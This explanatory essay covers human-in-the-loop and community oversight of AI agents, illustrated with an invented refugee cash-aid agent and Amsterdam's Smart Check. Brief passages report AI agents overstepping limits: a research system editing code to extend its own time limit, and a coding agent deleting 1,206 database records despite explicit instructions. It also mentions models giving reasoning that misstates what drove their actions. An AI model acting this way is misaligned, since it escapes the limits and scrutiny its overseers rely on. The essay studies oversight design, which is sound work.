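# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI agents by community-defined ethical standards

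## What it means to keep a human in the loop of an AI agent

Keeping a human in the loop of an automated system means requiring a person to approve an action before it takes effect. The phrase is older than today's AI, but companies and governments now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is built on a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It carries out a task in several steps, using tools to read files, update records or send messages. Organisations that use agents in aid, welfare or health care often promise that the agent only assists a person, who makes the decisions.

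A promise to keep a human in the loop leaves open what the agent can do before that person checks its work, who the person is, and whose idea of a right outcome they apply. The people with most at stake are the affected community, meaning everyone whose access to help, services or rights the agent's work influences, whether or not they ever use the agent. Such a community can write down the outcomes and limits it wants a system to respect in a document called a community standard.

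### How an agent carries out one task

A hypothetical cash-aid programme in a refugee camp, with invented figures, illustrates the roles involved. An aid organisation pays cash to families who meet its criteria, and an AI agent prepares the applications. The company that built the agent is the provider. The aid organisation, which uses the agent on its own cases, is the deployer. Its caseworkers are the reviewers, who approve, change or reject what the agent proposes.

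For each application, the agent receives a goal in ordinary language, such as "check this family against the eligibility rules and prepare an outcome". The model turns the goal into a plan: read the form, find the family in the camp registry, compare household size and income with the rules, look for a duplicate claim, and write up the result. The model only produces text, so when a step requires a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as a registry search with a name and a case number. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls this surrounding software the harness, which contains the loop of requests and results, the tools and the guardrails. When the model has nothing left to request, it produces a result.

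Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, break a run into much the same parts: a goal, the model's reading of the goal, a plan, actions, and an output with a trace of what the agent did. Their main point is that someone who gives an agent a goal delegates discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow, as well as the action that a user of a navigation app delegates. Suppose the registry search finds nothing because a clerk once spelled the family's name differently when copying it from another script. The agent might try other spellings, ask a caseworker, or treat the family as unregistered and propose a refusal. The model chooses between these options during the run, without a decision from anyone at the aid organisation.

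Passi and Singh call the room for such drift the goal-plan-execution gap. Their real-world example is a system for automating scientific research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran over the time limit its testers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail in such ways less often, but not to stop failing altogether, because each translation from goal to plan and from plan to action can go wrong on its own.

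An agent can also reach a correct result in a way that nobody would defend. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguish a method (the agreed way of doing a task, which others can check and contest) from an agent's working, which may include shortcuts and improvised steps that the output does not show. Their concern is with scientific evidence, but it applies fairly directly to cash aid, because a refused family wants to know the reason, and the reason recorded in the file may not be what produced the refusal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which models gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions.

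The same paper distinguishes agents from chatbots by the number of steps they take. A basic chatbot produces one output per query, and a person decides whether to use it. An agent takes many steps without direct human involvement, faster than its user can meaningfully review them. By the time anyone reads the result, an error may already be in the registry.

### Proposing, deciding and carrying out

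In a paper-based aid office, a clerk recommends an outcome, an officer signs, and a cashier pays or doesn't pay. Different people do each step, so it is easy to see who decided. With an AI agent, the separation between these steps depends on software permissions.

Suppose the agent can write only to a "proposed outcome" field. A caseworker reads the proposal and enters the real outcome in a status field, which the payment system reads. The agent proposes, the caseworker decides and the payment system carries out the decision. Now suppose the agent can also write to the status field, perhaps to save the caseworkers some typing. When it writes "refused" there, that one tool call is the proposal, the decision and the execution. This can happen without anyone having chosen to let the agent decide, and the organisation's policy may still describe it as an assistant. *Singapore launches new Model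 AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, identifies agents' ability to change their environment, for example by updating a customer database, as a source of new risk.

The final decision is the act that changes a person's situation, even if it isn't labeled a decision. If the agent marks an application "incomplete" or leaves it in a queue, the family gets no money that week. A rule that sends a caseworker only the applications marked "refused" would miss both cases.

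Telling the agent in writing to leave decisions to people does not restore the separation. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells Fortune's account of an entrepreneur who was using Replit's coding agent to build software on top of a contacts database. He had written his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, and it was able to do so regardless of its instructions. One secondhand anecdote does not show how often this happens, but it illustrates the difference between an instruction, which the model may or may not follow, and a permission, which the surrounding software enforces.

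An approval gate limits what an agent is permitted to do. The software stops the agent at a set point until a reviewer has decided. The Singapore government's framework for agents calls for both kinds of limit. Organisations should restrict an agent's access to tools and data and define the checkpoints at which a human must approve, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI.

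### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on oversight usually distinguish three arrangements, and European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists all of them as ways to keep AI under human oversight. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* has short definitions, which translate to the camp like this:

| Arrangement | What the person does | In the camp |
|---|---|---|
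| Human in the loop | Approves each decision before anyone acts on it | No refusal enters the registry until a caseworker approves it |
| Human on the loop | Watches the system in real time and can intervene | The agent records outcomes itself; a caseworker follows them on a screen and can stop or reverse one |
| Human in command | Shapes how the organisation uses and evaluates the system over time | The programme's head decides whether the agent should handle refusals at all |

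An organisation can have all three at once. The first two differ mostly in timing, which matters a good deal for a refusal because a caseworker on the loop may reverse it after the family has heard it and gone home.

"Human in the loop" is often used more loosely than in the table. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to AI systems that include human feedback or intervention, where people may guide the system, correct its errors or make the final decisions. Under that definition, a deployer could say it keeps humans in the loop even if no caseworker sees a refusal before it takes effect.

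Some of this looseness comes from the term's history. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three fields whose meanings have since merged. In aviation, the human in the loop must prevent unintended harm while a machine does most of the work. For this meaning they cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), known for arguing that automation wears down the skills its operators need when it fails, and a recent article by Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz on what AI "co-pilots" can learn from cockpits. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human must authorise a consequential action. The sources cited for this meaning include *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 report on "killer robots" by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic. In machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* describes that role as the work of annotators or reviewers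 in the training, evaluation or operation of a model.

Mitchell and colleagues cover all this in a single sentence with references, so it is better read as a useful classification of how humans are used than as a detailed history. A caseworker in the camp who clicks "approve" on a refusal may be doing all three jobs at once. She is supposed to catch the agent's mistake, she authorises the refusal, and the provider may later use her click as training data. Catching a mistake takes time and access to the file, while authorising takes only the formal power to approve. Training data can come from people who labelled old applications months earlier and never see a new one. When a deployer says there is a human in the loop, it is worth asking which of these jobs the human has.

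### Why the human in the loop may be a stranger

None of these definitions specifies which human is in the loop. Much of the research on overseeing agents assumes that the overseer is the user, who gives the agent a task and wants it done well. Mitchell and colleagues focus explicitly on people who are both user and overseer, and Passi and Singh studied scientists testing agents on laboratory work. Such users have reason to care about an agent's mistakes, which spoil their own work.

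A family applying for cash in the camp is not the user. The reviewer is an employee of the deployer, and if she lets a wrong refusal through, the family goes without money and she loses nothing. She may not speak the family's language or even be in the country. Helen McElhinney directs CDAC Network, which works with humanitarian and media organisations on communication with people in crises. In her February 2026 article *Community-in-the-loop*, she writes that the human in the loop "could simply be a technical advisor at headquarters". She wants aid organisations to keep the human in the loop and go a step further, to what she calls community in the loop.

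McElhinney means by this that people affected by a crisis take part in designing, using and overseeing the AI systems that affect their lives. She thinks they should influence a system's architecture, guardrails and red lines rather than only be consulted, especially where the risk is high. They should also know when AI materially influences a decision about them, get an explanation they can follow, and have a clear way to reach a human who will review the decision. CDAC Network has since built a governance procedure around the idea, called the SAFE AI Framework. She reports that refugees in Kakuma camp in Kenya gave early guidance on it, including on who bears the consequences when a system fails.

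There are two arguments for involving affected communities in oversight. The first is that the people who bear the consequences of a system should have a say in it. The second is that they know things others miss. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework* claims that affected communities know things about how AI behaves in their setting that internal testing does not catch. Residents of the invented camp, for instance, would probably know that clerks spell the same family name three ways.

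The knowledge argument is plausible, but it is empirical, and McElhinney's article, which is advocacy, does not compare systems built with and without community participation. If knowledge were the only reason to involve residents, an aid organisation could collect what it needed with a good survey and still make every decision itself. McElhinney warns against something close to this. When organisations use AI to re-analyse old needs assessments and feedback, they risk "a false sense of participation", in which historical data replaces present dialogue. Her case seems to rest more on the argument about power, which would hold even if residents knew nothing the testers had missed.

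In community in the loop, the affected community has a say in the rules, in whether to use the system, and in whether to continue using it. A caseworker must still review individual applications. Residents do not have to approve them, which in a camp would mean neighbours reading each other's income and family details, and few people would want that. The name is therefore slightly misleading, because the community's role is closer to human in command than to human in the loop.

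Others in the aid sector hold a milder version of the same view. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a short guide written with Data Friendly Space and dated May 2026, tells aid workers that the human in the loop "shouldn't only mean staff". It recommends channels through which people in crises can flag errors, ask questions and contest decisions, though only "where possible". The guide also reports that 75% of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI tools for work, while fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy. Many of those tools are presumably chatbots rather than agents, but most of the organisations still have no formal AI policy for a community to influence.

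### The camp in numbers

Each week the agent in the invented camp prepares 1,000 applications, one per family. It proposes approving 750 and refusing 250, and 40 of its proposals are wrong.

| The agent proposes | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 735 | 15 | 750 |
| Refusal | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

A wrong approval sends cash to a family that does not qualify, and a wrong refusal turns away a family that does. The agent is right 96% of the time, but 10% of its refusals are wrong, compared with 2% of its approvals. If every proposal took effect unchanged, 25 of the 760 families who qualify, or about one in thirty, would go without aid. The caseworkers do not know which 40 proposals are wrong. Together they have 3,600 minutes a week for review, or 3.6 minutes per application if they open every file.

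The residents have set three requirements, which make up their community standard:

- Nobody is refused unless a person has read the file.
- Eligible families are not turned away more often because of their language.
- Everyone refused is told why and can appeal within a week.

The requirement about reading goes slightly beyond the usual definition of a human in the loop, which a caseworker can meet by approving a refusal without opening the file. The requirement about reasons and appeals matters only after the final decision, when the approval step is over. The requirement about language is harder to check. A caseworker could read every refused file carefully and still not notice that most of the wrong refusals fall on speakers of one language, because no single file shows this. Someone has to count across many weeks of cases, which is possible only if the aid organisation has recorded which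 language each family speaks.

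## How a community decides which outcomes are acceptable

The example of the invented camp leaves out how its residents agreed on the three requirements. In practice, someone has to settle who the relevant residents are, who can speak for them, what they may decide, what happens when they disagree, and when to ask them again. Researchers don't yet have much systematic evidence on how to do this well. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026), who built an open atlas of participatory AI projects, describes the evidence on how organisers arrange participation as fragmented. Conclusions therefore depend heavily on a few well-described cases, several of which were reported by the people who ran them.

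### Who counts as affected

An aid organisation that wanted to hear from affected families would probably start with its list of current cash recipients. That list leaves out some of the people with the most to say about whether the system is fair. If the agent's proposals took effect unchanged, it would wrongly refuse cash to 25 eligible families a week, and those families wouldn't be on the list. The list also omits families that never applied because a neighbour had a bad experience.

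The agent also affects some people who never applied. When it looks for duplicate claims, it compares each application with other records in the registry, so one family's record can count against another's. In *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, the companion to CDAC Network's SAFE AI Framework, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems often make decisions about people by inference from data those people did not provide. They want organisations to identify such groups early and consider who represents them, because the people in the workshop may not be the people the system affects.

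One workable method is to go through the agent's possible actions and ask whose situation each could change. A refusal affects the applicant and everyone in the household. A duplicate flag affects two families. A wrong approval spends money that another family could have had, and a leak from the registry could endanger anyone in it, including people hiding from the government they fled. The resulting list includes many more people than the applicants. The aid organisation still draws it up, so it makes the first important choice before any resident has a say. It can at least publish the list and let people argue that they belong on it.

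### Who speaks for them

A workshop can't include every affected family, so a smaller group has to represent the rest. Camp leaders are the easiest to find, but Lokot (2023) warns that participation can reinforce the views of those who already hold power, especially men. Open invitations have a different bias. Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, observes that educated, tech-savvy people often dominate participatory AI projects because organisers find them easier to reach.

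The aid organisation could instead draw names at random from the registry, reserve places for speakers of the smaller languages and hold separate sessions for women. A draw would still miss families who never registered, so the organisation would need help from local groups who know them. McElhinney and colleagues add that organisations should pay participants. They call co-design that relies on unpaid community labour another form of participation washing, their term for involvement that gives people no real power. They also recommend letting people give feedback under a pseudonym, since speaking up can expose them to surveillance or reprisals. Even without such threats, a family that depends on an aid organisation for income may hesitate to criticise it at the organisation's own meeting.

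Organisers sometimes call a project participatory even though they have left out the people it affects. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists Project Dorian, an effort to adapt AI for humanitarian settings, as one of its nine examples of participatory AI, and gives the participants as NGO staff and data scientists. These participants can improve a system, but they can't speak for refugees about which errors are tolerable.

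AI companies have run a different kind of exercise for their general-purpose models. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a research model on the principles that won broad support. In a 2025 exercise that OpenAI called collective alignment, more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked chatbot answers to contentious questions. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models, and changed some passages. In both exercises, the company chose the question and decided what to do with the results.

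Samples like these suit a product that almost anyone might use, but they are a poor substitute for an affected community, partly because they include so few of its members. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare at the end of 2024, in a country of roughly 18 million, so a representative sample of 1,000 Dutch residents would include about two of them. Most of the others might have thoughtful opinions about welfare fraud, but a wrongful investigation in Amsterdam wouldn't harm them. National samples also tend to get general questions. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI system should treat people fairly, but that doesn't settle whether an agent may leave an application in a queue when a registry search finds nothing.

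Having a language model play a refugee is cheaper than consulting real refugees. In 2025 a research centre at the United Nations University tried this with Amina, an AI avatar of a fictional woman who had fled Sudan for a camp in Chad. The approach has some merit because real consultation is slow, tires people who have already answered many surveys, and can put them at risk. With a simulation, researchers can test a questionnaire before using it with families.

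But an avatar can only recombine what people have already written about refugees. In *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Williams argues that generative models, when asked to describe humanitarian crises, routinely reduce the people in them to passive victims. She offers this as an observation from practice and doesn't measure it. Better models may well do this less. The larger problem is that even a perfect avatar wouldn't go without cash when the agent is wrong, and couldn't withdraw consent or stop the agent. An aid organisation could reasonably use an avatar to test the wording of its questions, as long as it doesn't treat the answers as anybody's permission.

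### Consultation, co-design and veto

Once the aid organisation has gathered the right people, it has to tell them what they can decide. The options differ most clearly in what happens when residents object. Suppose they don't want the agent to prepare refusals at all. Under consultation, the organisation listens and then does what it thinks best, which may be to go ahead. Under co-design, residents and the organisation work out the system together, with shares of influence they agreed beforehand, so both sides reconsider the plan. Under a veto, the agent doesn't prepare refusals, whatever the organisation thinks.

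A veto and co-design give residents different powers. Residents who hold only a veto can block a bad system but can't improve it, so they may have to choose between a flawed agent and a slow office. Even a large part in the design may leave residents with no power to stop the result. A community would usually want both a veto and a part in the design.

The SAFE AI Framework attempts to fix when each is due. In McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, published in May, the community's part grows with the risk of the system:

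| Tier | Kind of use | The community's part | Example in the camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal, advisory and easy to reverse | Staff keep affected people in mind; full co-design not expected | Drafting a funding report |
| 2, enhanced | Shapes priorities or operational choices, with human oversight | Targeted co-design | Suggesting which blocks of the camp staff should visit first |
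| 3, high risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Full co-design mandatory | Preparing cash refusals |

McElhinney and colleagues name eligibility and verification among the uses that call for their co-design guidance in full, and they tell organisations to apply the higher tier when in doubt. Both instructions make it hard for an aid organisation to argue that its cash-aid agent belongs in Tier 2 because a caseworker retains oversight and the agent only shapes her choices. If that argument were accepted, promising a human in the loop would reduce the community's say, which seems backwards.

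Co-design is mandatory in Tier 3, but the framework is voluntary, and its disclaimer states that it creates no binding obligations. Under the framework, an organisation that skips co-design therefore breaks only a standard it chose to follow. CDAC Network has since replaced the May edition with version 1.2, dated August 2026, and the network's *SAFE AI* page still lists co-design as mandatory in Tier 3.

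Co-design under the framework includes drawing red lines, which are things the system must never do and ethical risks nobody will accept. Humanitarian organisations and communities are supposed to define these lines together and write them down. Examples in the tools and guidance include barring AI outputs from life-altering decisions, keeping a system away from children and their personal information, and forbidding it to process personally identifiable information. The first example, taken literally, could rule out the camp's agent, since losing a cash grant may well change a refugee family's life. Residents who want the agent for its speed would have to choose a narrower line, such as their requirement that a person read every file before a refusal.

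The community should also discuss how its data may be used. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that technical safeguards do not establish who has authority over humanitarian data or who can approve its reuse. In the camp, this would mean asking residents whether the provider may train its next model on their applications. A family that shared its income details to get cash probably did not expect them to be used that way.

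An organisation could follow much of the advice in McElhinney and colleagues' framework and still leave residents with something weaker than a veto. The framework refers to communities' "rights to consultation and veto". Its tools and guidance include the condition that communities can trigger a review at the decision gates, the checkpoints between stages, and can require the system to pause or stop. But the same list of conditions lets the organisation make some decisions alone, provided that it says so and gives its reasons. At an earlier stage, the organisation is to "determine whether" communities can object to a design and trigger a review.

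McElhinney and colleagues regard it as a red line if communities cannot hold real influence over whether a Tier 3 system is built and how it operates, and say such a system should not be deployed. Few organisations could meet this condition today. The same team admits that genuine co-design is "really rare" in the humanitarian sector, where organisations mostly consult communities instead. Applied strictly, the condition would stop most high-risk systems from launching, but organisations seem more likely to call their consultations co-design unless a funder or an auditor checks.

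### What an objection was worth in Amsterdam

Amsterdam provides an unusually well-documented case of a community body that opposed a system but had no power to block it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that were likely to contain fraud or serious errors. Smart Check was not an agent, since it only scored applications. But a high score could lead to a referral to the investigations department, whose officers can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits, and whose inquiries can delay payments.

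Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, shows how carefully the city designed its welfare model. Until then, caseworkers had read each application and forwarded the suspicious ones, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model that would eventually take over this first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the real errors. It trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model that lets people trace each score to the characteristics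 behind it. They defined fairness as similar rates of wrongful investigation for applicants from different groups.

In the autumn of 2021, the city took the plan to its Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefits recipients and advocates. After three meetings the city had cut the number of variables and dropped age, partly because of the council's feedback, but the members remained opposed. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

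The city went ahead with the project after its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved it. In a first test in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected for this by reweighting past cases in the training data, after which the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates.

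In the live pilot, which the city scheduled to start in March 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications that human reviewers also looked at. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than a caseworker at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the shelving of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

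The council was right to fear discrimination, but its written objection went further. Members also thought it wrong to score every applicant to catch so few frauds, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model. City officials tested for bias because they could measure it, and they later gave bias as their reason for stopping. They never really answered the council's question about whether scoring everyone was proportionate.

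The case also contains a decent argument against giving such a council a veto. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed that the council would never have approved Smart Check, because welfare had become an emotional subject after the national government falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. If he was right, a veto could give the final decision to people whom no evidence would persuade. But those people had good reason to distrust the city's assurances, and the pilot later showed that their distrust was partly justified.

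The second argument seems stronger to me than the first would on its own, because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A veto leaves the old process in place, and that process may be bad too.

In the city's own tests, its caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. When the pilot ended, applicants went back to those caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told reporters that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. A community that can veto new systems therefore also needs some say over the current one, because rejecting a new system leaves the existing one in place.

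### Participation for show, and participation too late

Critics of participation have long suspected that it mainly serves the organisers. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate" but ending with "they profit". Lokot recounts a humanitarian version of this complaint, in which organisations invite refugees onto advisory groups and then ignore what they say.

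Refugees in Kenya made much the same complaint. In December 2024, CDAC Network and the media organisation FilmAid Kenya ran a pilot in Kakuma Refugee Camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei Settlement. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls it the first documented effort to engage refugee communities in AI design and governance. One participant said, "We need to be involved in decisions because we refugees are the ones affected". McElhinney and colleagues, who drew on the pilot for the SAFE AI Framework, report that the research found organisations had sometimes consulted communities and then ignored their views.

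Based on their fieldwork, the researchers attribute the risk of empty participation to unequal power between those who give aid and those who receive it, and between technical experts and people with lived experience, rather than to refugees' lack of knowledge about AI. If they are right, teaching residents how AI works would help them follow a discussion but would not make anyone act on what residents said.

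Kakuma is limited evidence that co-design works, which is a separate question from whether it is needed. The exercise was a structured pilot with no live system at stake, so it could not show what an aid organisation does when residents' wishes cost it money. Those who report on it also promote the approach. The pilot also depended on trust that FilmAid Kenya had built over years in the camp, whereas the framework estimates that a Tier 2 system, which requires some co-design, typically takes one to two weeks to go through the whole process.

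The tokenism objection is strongest against exercises that could only have ended in approval. It is better to judge an exercise by whether participants changed anything and could have stopped the project than by how many meetings it held. Amsterdam's council led the city to drop variables, but it could not have stopped the project. In Austin, Texas, the non-profit Measure brought together about 409 residents in five meetings between 2025 and 2026 to discuss how the city should oversee AI. Styles and colleagues, among them Measure's founder, report that the residents' views informed recommendations for city policy. That is more than a survey usually achieves, although recommendations do not bind the city.

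Some critics would say that token participation is worse than none because it lends a system legitimacy it hasn't earned. They may be right about consultation that organisers pass off as co-design. But dropping participation would leave the organisation to decide alone, which the critics are unlikely to want. If residents know from the start that the organisation will have the final word, the consultation at least doesn't mislead them, and they can decide whether it is worth their time.

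Communities are also sometimes consulted late. Amsterdam's Participation Council first saw Smart Check about two years after design work began. Something similar happened with aid policy in Kakuma, though no AI was involved. Yahya (2025), a refugee and researcher who has lived in the camp for more than a decade, describes in *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* how aid agencies replaced uniform support with support based on each household's vulnerability. *A New Approach to Refugee Inclusion* (Pourzand, 2025) summarises an article by Bahana Mirindi Hydrogene, who argues that agencies consulted refugees only after designing the policy. Hydrogene also describes protests, food rations cut to 40%, and the withdrawal of aid from people labelled self-reliant.

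Kakuma's dispute matters for the invented camp because the agent applies eligibility criteria. If residents join the discussion only when the agent is introduced, they can demand that it apply the criteria accurately and in every language, but the criteria themselves are no longer up for discussion. The agent could then fully meet the community standard while denying cash to families who most residents think should get it.

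McElhinney and colleagues advise organisations to start talking to communities before presenting AI as an option, so that doing without it remains a real possibility. *Participatory AI* (2025), a set of case studies in the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with its users, describes a case where early involvement led to a refusal. Participants in a project called Wikinsert explicitly rejected automation, and the developers avoided building features nobody wanted. The paper argues that early engagement pays for itself in this way. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same projects without participation to compare the costs.

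An aid organisation that must get cash to people in an emergency can't wait for months of workshops, but its caseworkers can pay them under the existing process while the discussion about the agent continues. The urgency is therefore not a reason to skip that discussion. If an agent is already running, involving residents late is still better than never involving them. McElhinney and colleagues recommend adding co-design afterwards, so that communities gain authority over how the system changes even if they had none over how it began.

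### When residents disagree

Residents will not all want the same thing. *The Right to AI* cites the PRISM dataset, a large collection of people's feedback on chatbots, as evidence that people from different cultures disagree about AI ethics, and a camp can include several cultures. A simple majority vote would let the largest group win every time, while requiring everyone to agree would let any single person block every proposal.

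Polis, an open-source tool for large group discussions, offers something in between. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. The software then looks for people who vote alike across many statements and sorts them into opinion groups. For each statement it calculates a score called group-informed consensus, by taking the following fraction for every group and multiplying the fractions together:

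(number agreeing + 1) / (number voting + 2)

Each fraction is roughly the share of the group that agrees. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps results based on few votes from looking more certain than they are. If two people in a group vote and both agree, the fraction is 3/4 instead of 1, and if nobody has voted yet, it is 1/2.

Suppose 120 camp residents vote on how the aid organisation should explain refusals, and Polis sorts them into a group of 100 and a group of 20. Most people in the smaller group speak a minority language. One statement is that the organisation should send letters at once, in the camp's main language only. The other is that it should take two days longer and write to each family in its own language.

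| Statement | Large group | Small group | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster letters in the main language | 80 of 100 | 8 of 20 | 73% | 0.32 |
| Slower letters in each family's language | 65 of 100 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 0.41 |

The faster letters score 81/102 × 9/22, or 0.79 × 0.41 = 0.32. The slower letters score 66/102 × 14/22, or 0.65 × 0.64 = 0.41. The faster letters would win a plain vote by eight percentage points, but the slower letters win under group-informed consensus because most of the smaller group opposes the faster ones and the larger group's strong support doesn't offset this.

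Multiplication has this effect because one low fraction makes the whole product low. If all 20 people in the small group disagreed with a statement, their fraction would be 1/22, and even unanimous support from the other 100 would leave the score below 0.05, so the smaller group would have something close to a veto. Whether 20 people should count for as much as 100 is a moral question, and anyone who uses the formula takes a position on it, perhaps without noticing. Giving the minority that much weight seems right for deciding which language refusals come in, but it may not be right for setting the aid office's opening hours.

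This partly answers the worry that "the community" really means its majority. But Polis forms its groups from votes, without data on which language anyone speaks. If speakers of the minority language disagreed among themselves on most other statements, the software could split them between the two groups, and their shared objection would barely affect either group's totals. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, raised a similar concern about Smart Check: a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. The aid organisation would therefore also need to count votes by language and gender, for residents willing to give those details.

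The score ranks statements but doesn't set a threshold for accepting them. It also falls as the number of groups rises. If about 80% of every group agrees, two groups give a score of roughly 0.64 and three groups roughly 0.51, so scores from separate exercises aren't comparable. The highest-ranked statements tend to be ones nobody could object to, such as "treat families with respect", which no caseworker or programmer could turn into a rule. Residents would still have to discuss the hard trade-offs, using the scores to see where they disagree.

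Some questions should not go to a vote. A majority in the camp might accept more wrong refusals for speakers of another language if its own applications were processed faster. The humanitarian principle of impartiality, which requires aid to be based on need alone, rules that out whatever the vote. The requirement about language in the camp's community standard works best as a minimum that residents can raise but not remove.

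### When to decide again

A community standard can go out of date even if its wording stays the same. New arrivals may speak a language that nobody considered, a donor may cut the budget, leaving the programme able to pay fewer families, or the provider may replace the model behind the agent. McElhinney and colleagues list events that should make an organisation reassess a system's risk tier and its earlier decisions, including a model update, a change of data source or supplier, reuse beyond the original purpose, a more sensitive setting, and complaints. They also want organisations to treat repeated community concerns as a warning even when the technical measurements look normal. This matters in the camp because residents may notice that one group keeps losing its cash long before anyone has enough cases to measure it.

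Reviewing the standard only after certain events is not enough, because after a few years many of the residents who set it may have left, and newcomers would live under rules they had no part in. Regular reviews on fixed dates deal with this, though someone has to pay for each one. Who can call a review between those dates also matters, because if only the aid organisation can, residents with a new grievance have to persuade the organisation they are complaining about.

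If decisions can be reopened, an organisation under financial pressure could keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. One safeguard is to make some parts of the standard harder to loosen than others. Residents might let the aid organisation change the format of refusal letters after a short consultation, but require a new vote, with each language group counted separately, to drop the rule that a person must read the file.

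## Turning a community's decisions into rules and tests for an agent

The residents of the invented camp want eligible families to get aid equally often whatever language they speak. Before anyone can test an agent against that wish, someone has to decide what counts as turning a family away, which families to compare, how big a difference is too big, and what happens when a test finds one. Technical staff will probably make most of these choices after the residents have finished their discussions, and each choice can make the test differ from what the residents meant.

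*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes context specification, a procedure for finding out what matters to people in a particular setting and turning it into things an evaluator can observe there. It starts with an item, a concern in somebody's own words. The team defines the item as a construct, a named property that nobody can observe directly, and then picks indicators, which are observable signs of it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a rail operator wants an AI system to rank job applicants, and someone worries that staff will rely on it too much. The construct is over-reliance, and the possible evidence includes how often staff override the ranking and whether they read the AI's summary before the application.

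Holmes and colleagues also distinguish problems that a computer test can reveal from those that only observation in use can reveal. For example, a computer test can show that the camp's agent misreads names, but not whether tired caseworkers approve its refusals without checking them, because that depends on their workload. The rail operator is invented, so there is no evidence yet of how well the procedure works under real deadlines and budgets.

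### One requirement, step by step

For the camp's language requirement, the passage from value to stopping condition could look like this:

| Step | In the camp |
|---|---|
| Value | Aid should not depend on which language a family speaks |
| Outcome | Eligible families get their cash equally often, whatever their language |
| Indicator | The share of eligible applicants whom the agent proposes to refuse, counted separately for each language |
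| Rule for the agent | If a registry search finds nothing, try other spellings; if that fails too, send the case to a caseworker |
| Test before use | Run the agent on past applications with known right answers and compare the shares |
| Condition for stopping | If the difference exceeds an agreed margin, the agent prepares no refusals and caseworkers do them by hand |

The agent's rule assumes that the cause is clerks spelling the same name in several ways. Holmes and colleagues call such an assumption a linking mechanism, a description of how a system's behaviour leads to an outcome in its setting. The model may instead misunderstand how speakers of the minority language describe their income. The agent could then follow the spelling rule perfectly and still refuse eligible families, so the test has to count refusals as well as check that the agent followed the rule.

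The test also needs an answer key. The office's old decisions make a poor one, because if caseworkers wrongly refused the same families in the past, an agent that copied their mistakes would get full marks. It would be better for experienced caseworkers, including some who read the minority language, to decide the test cases afresh without seeing the agent's proposals. This is slow work, and an organisation in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

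### What 96% accuracy hides

Suppose the aid organisation runs the test on a past week's 1,000 applications, and the results match the camp's ordinary week. Of the 760 eligible families, the agent proposes to refuse 25:

| Eligible applicants | Number | Proposed for refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority-language speakers | 143 | 15 | 10.5% |
| Everyone else | 617 | 10 | 1.6% |
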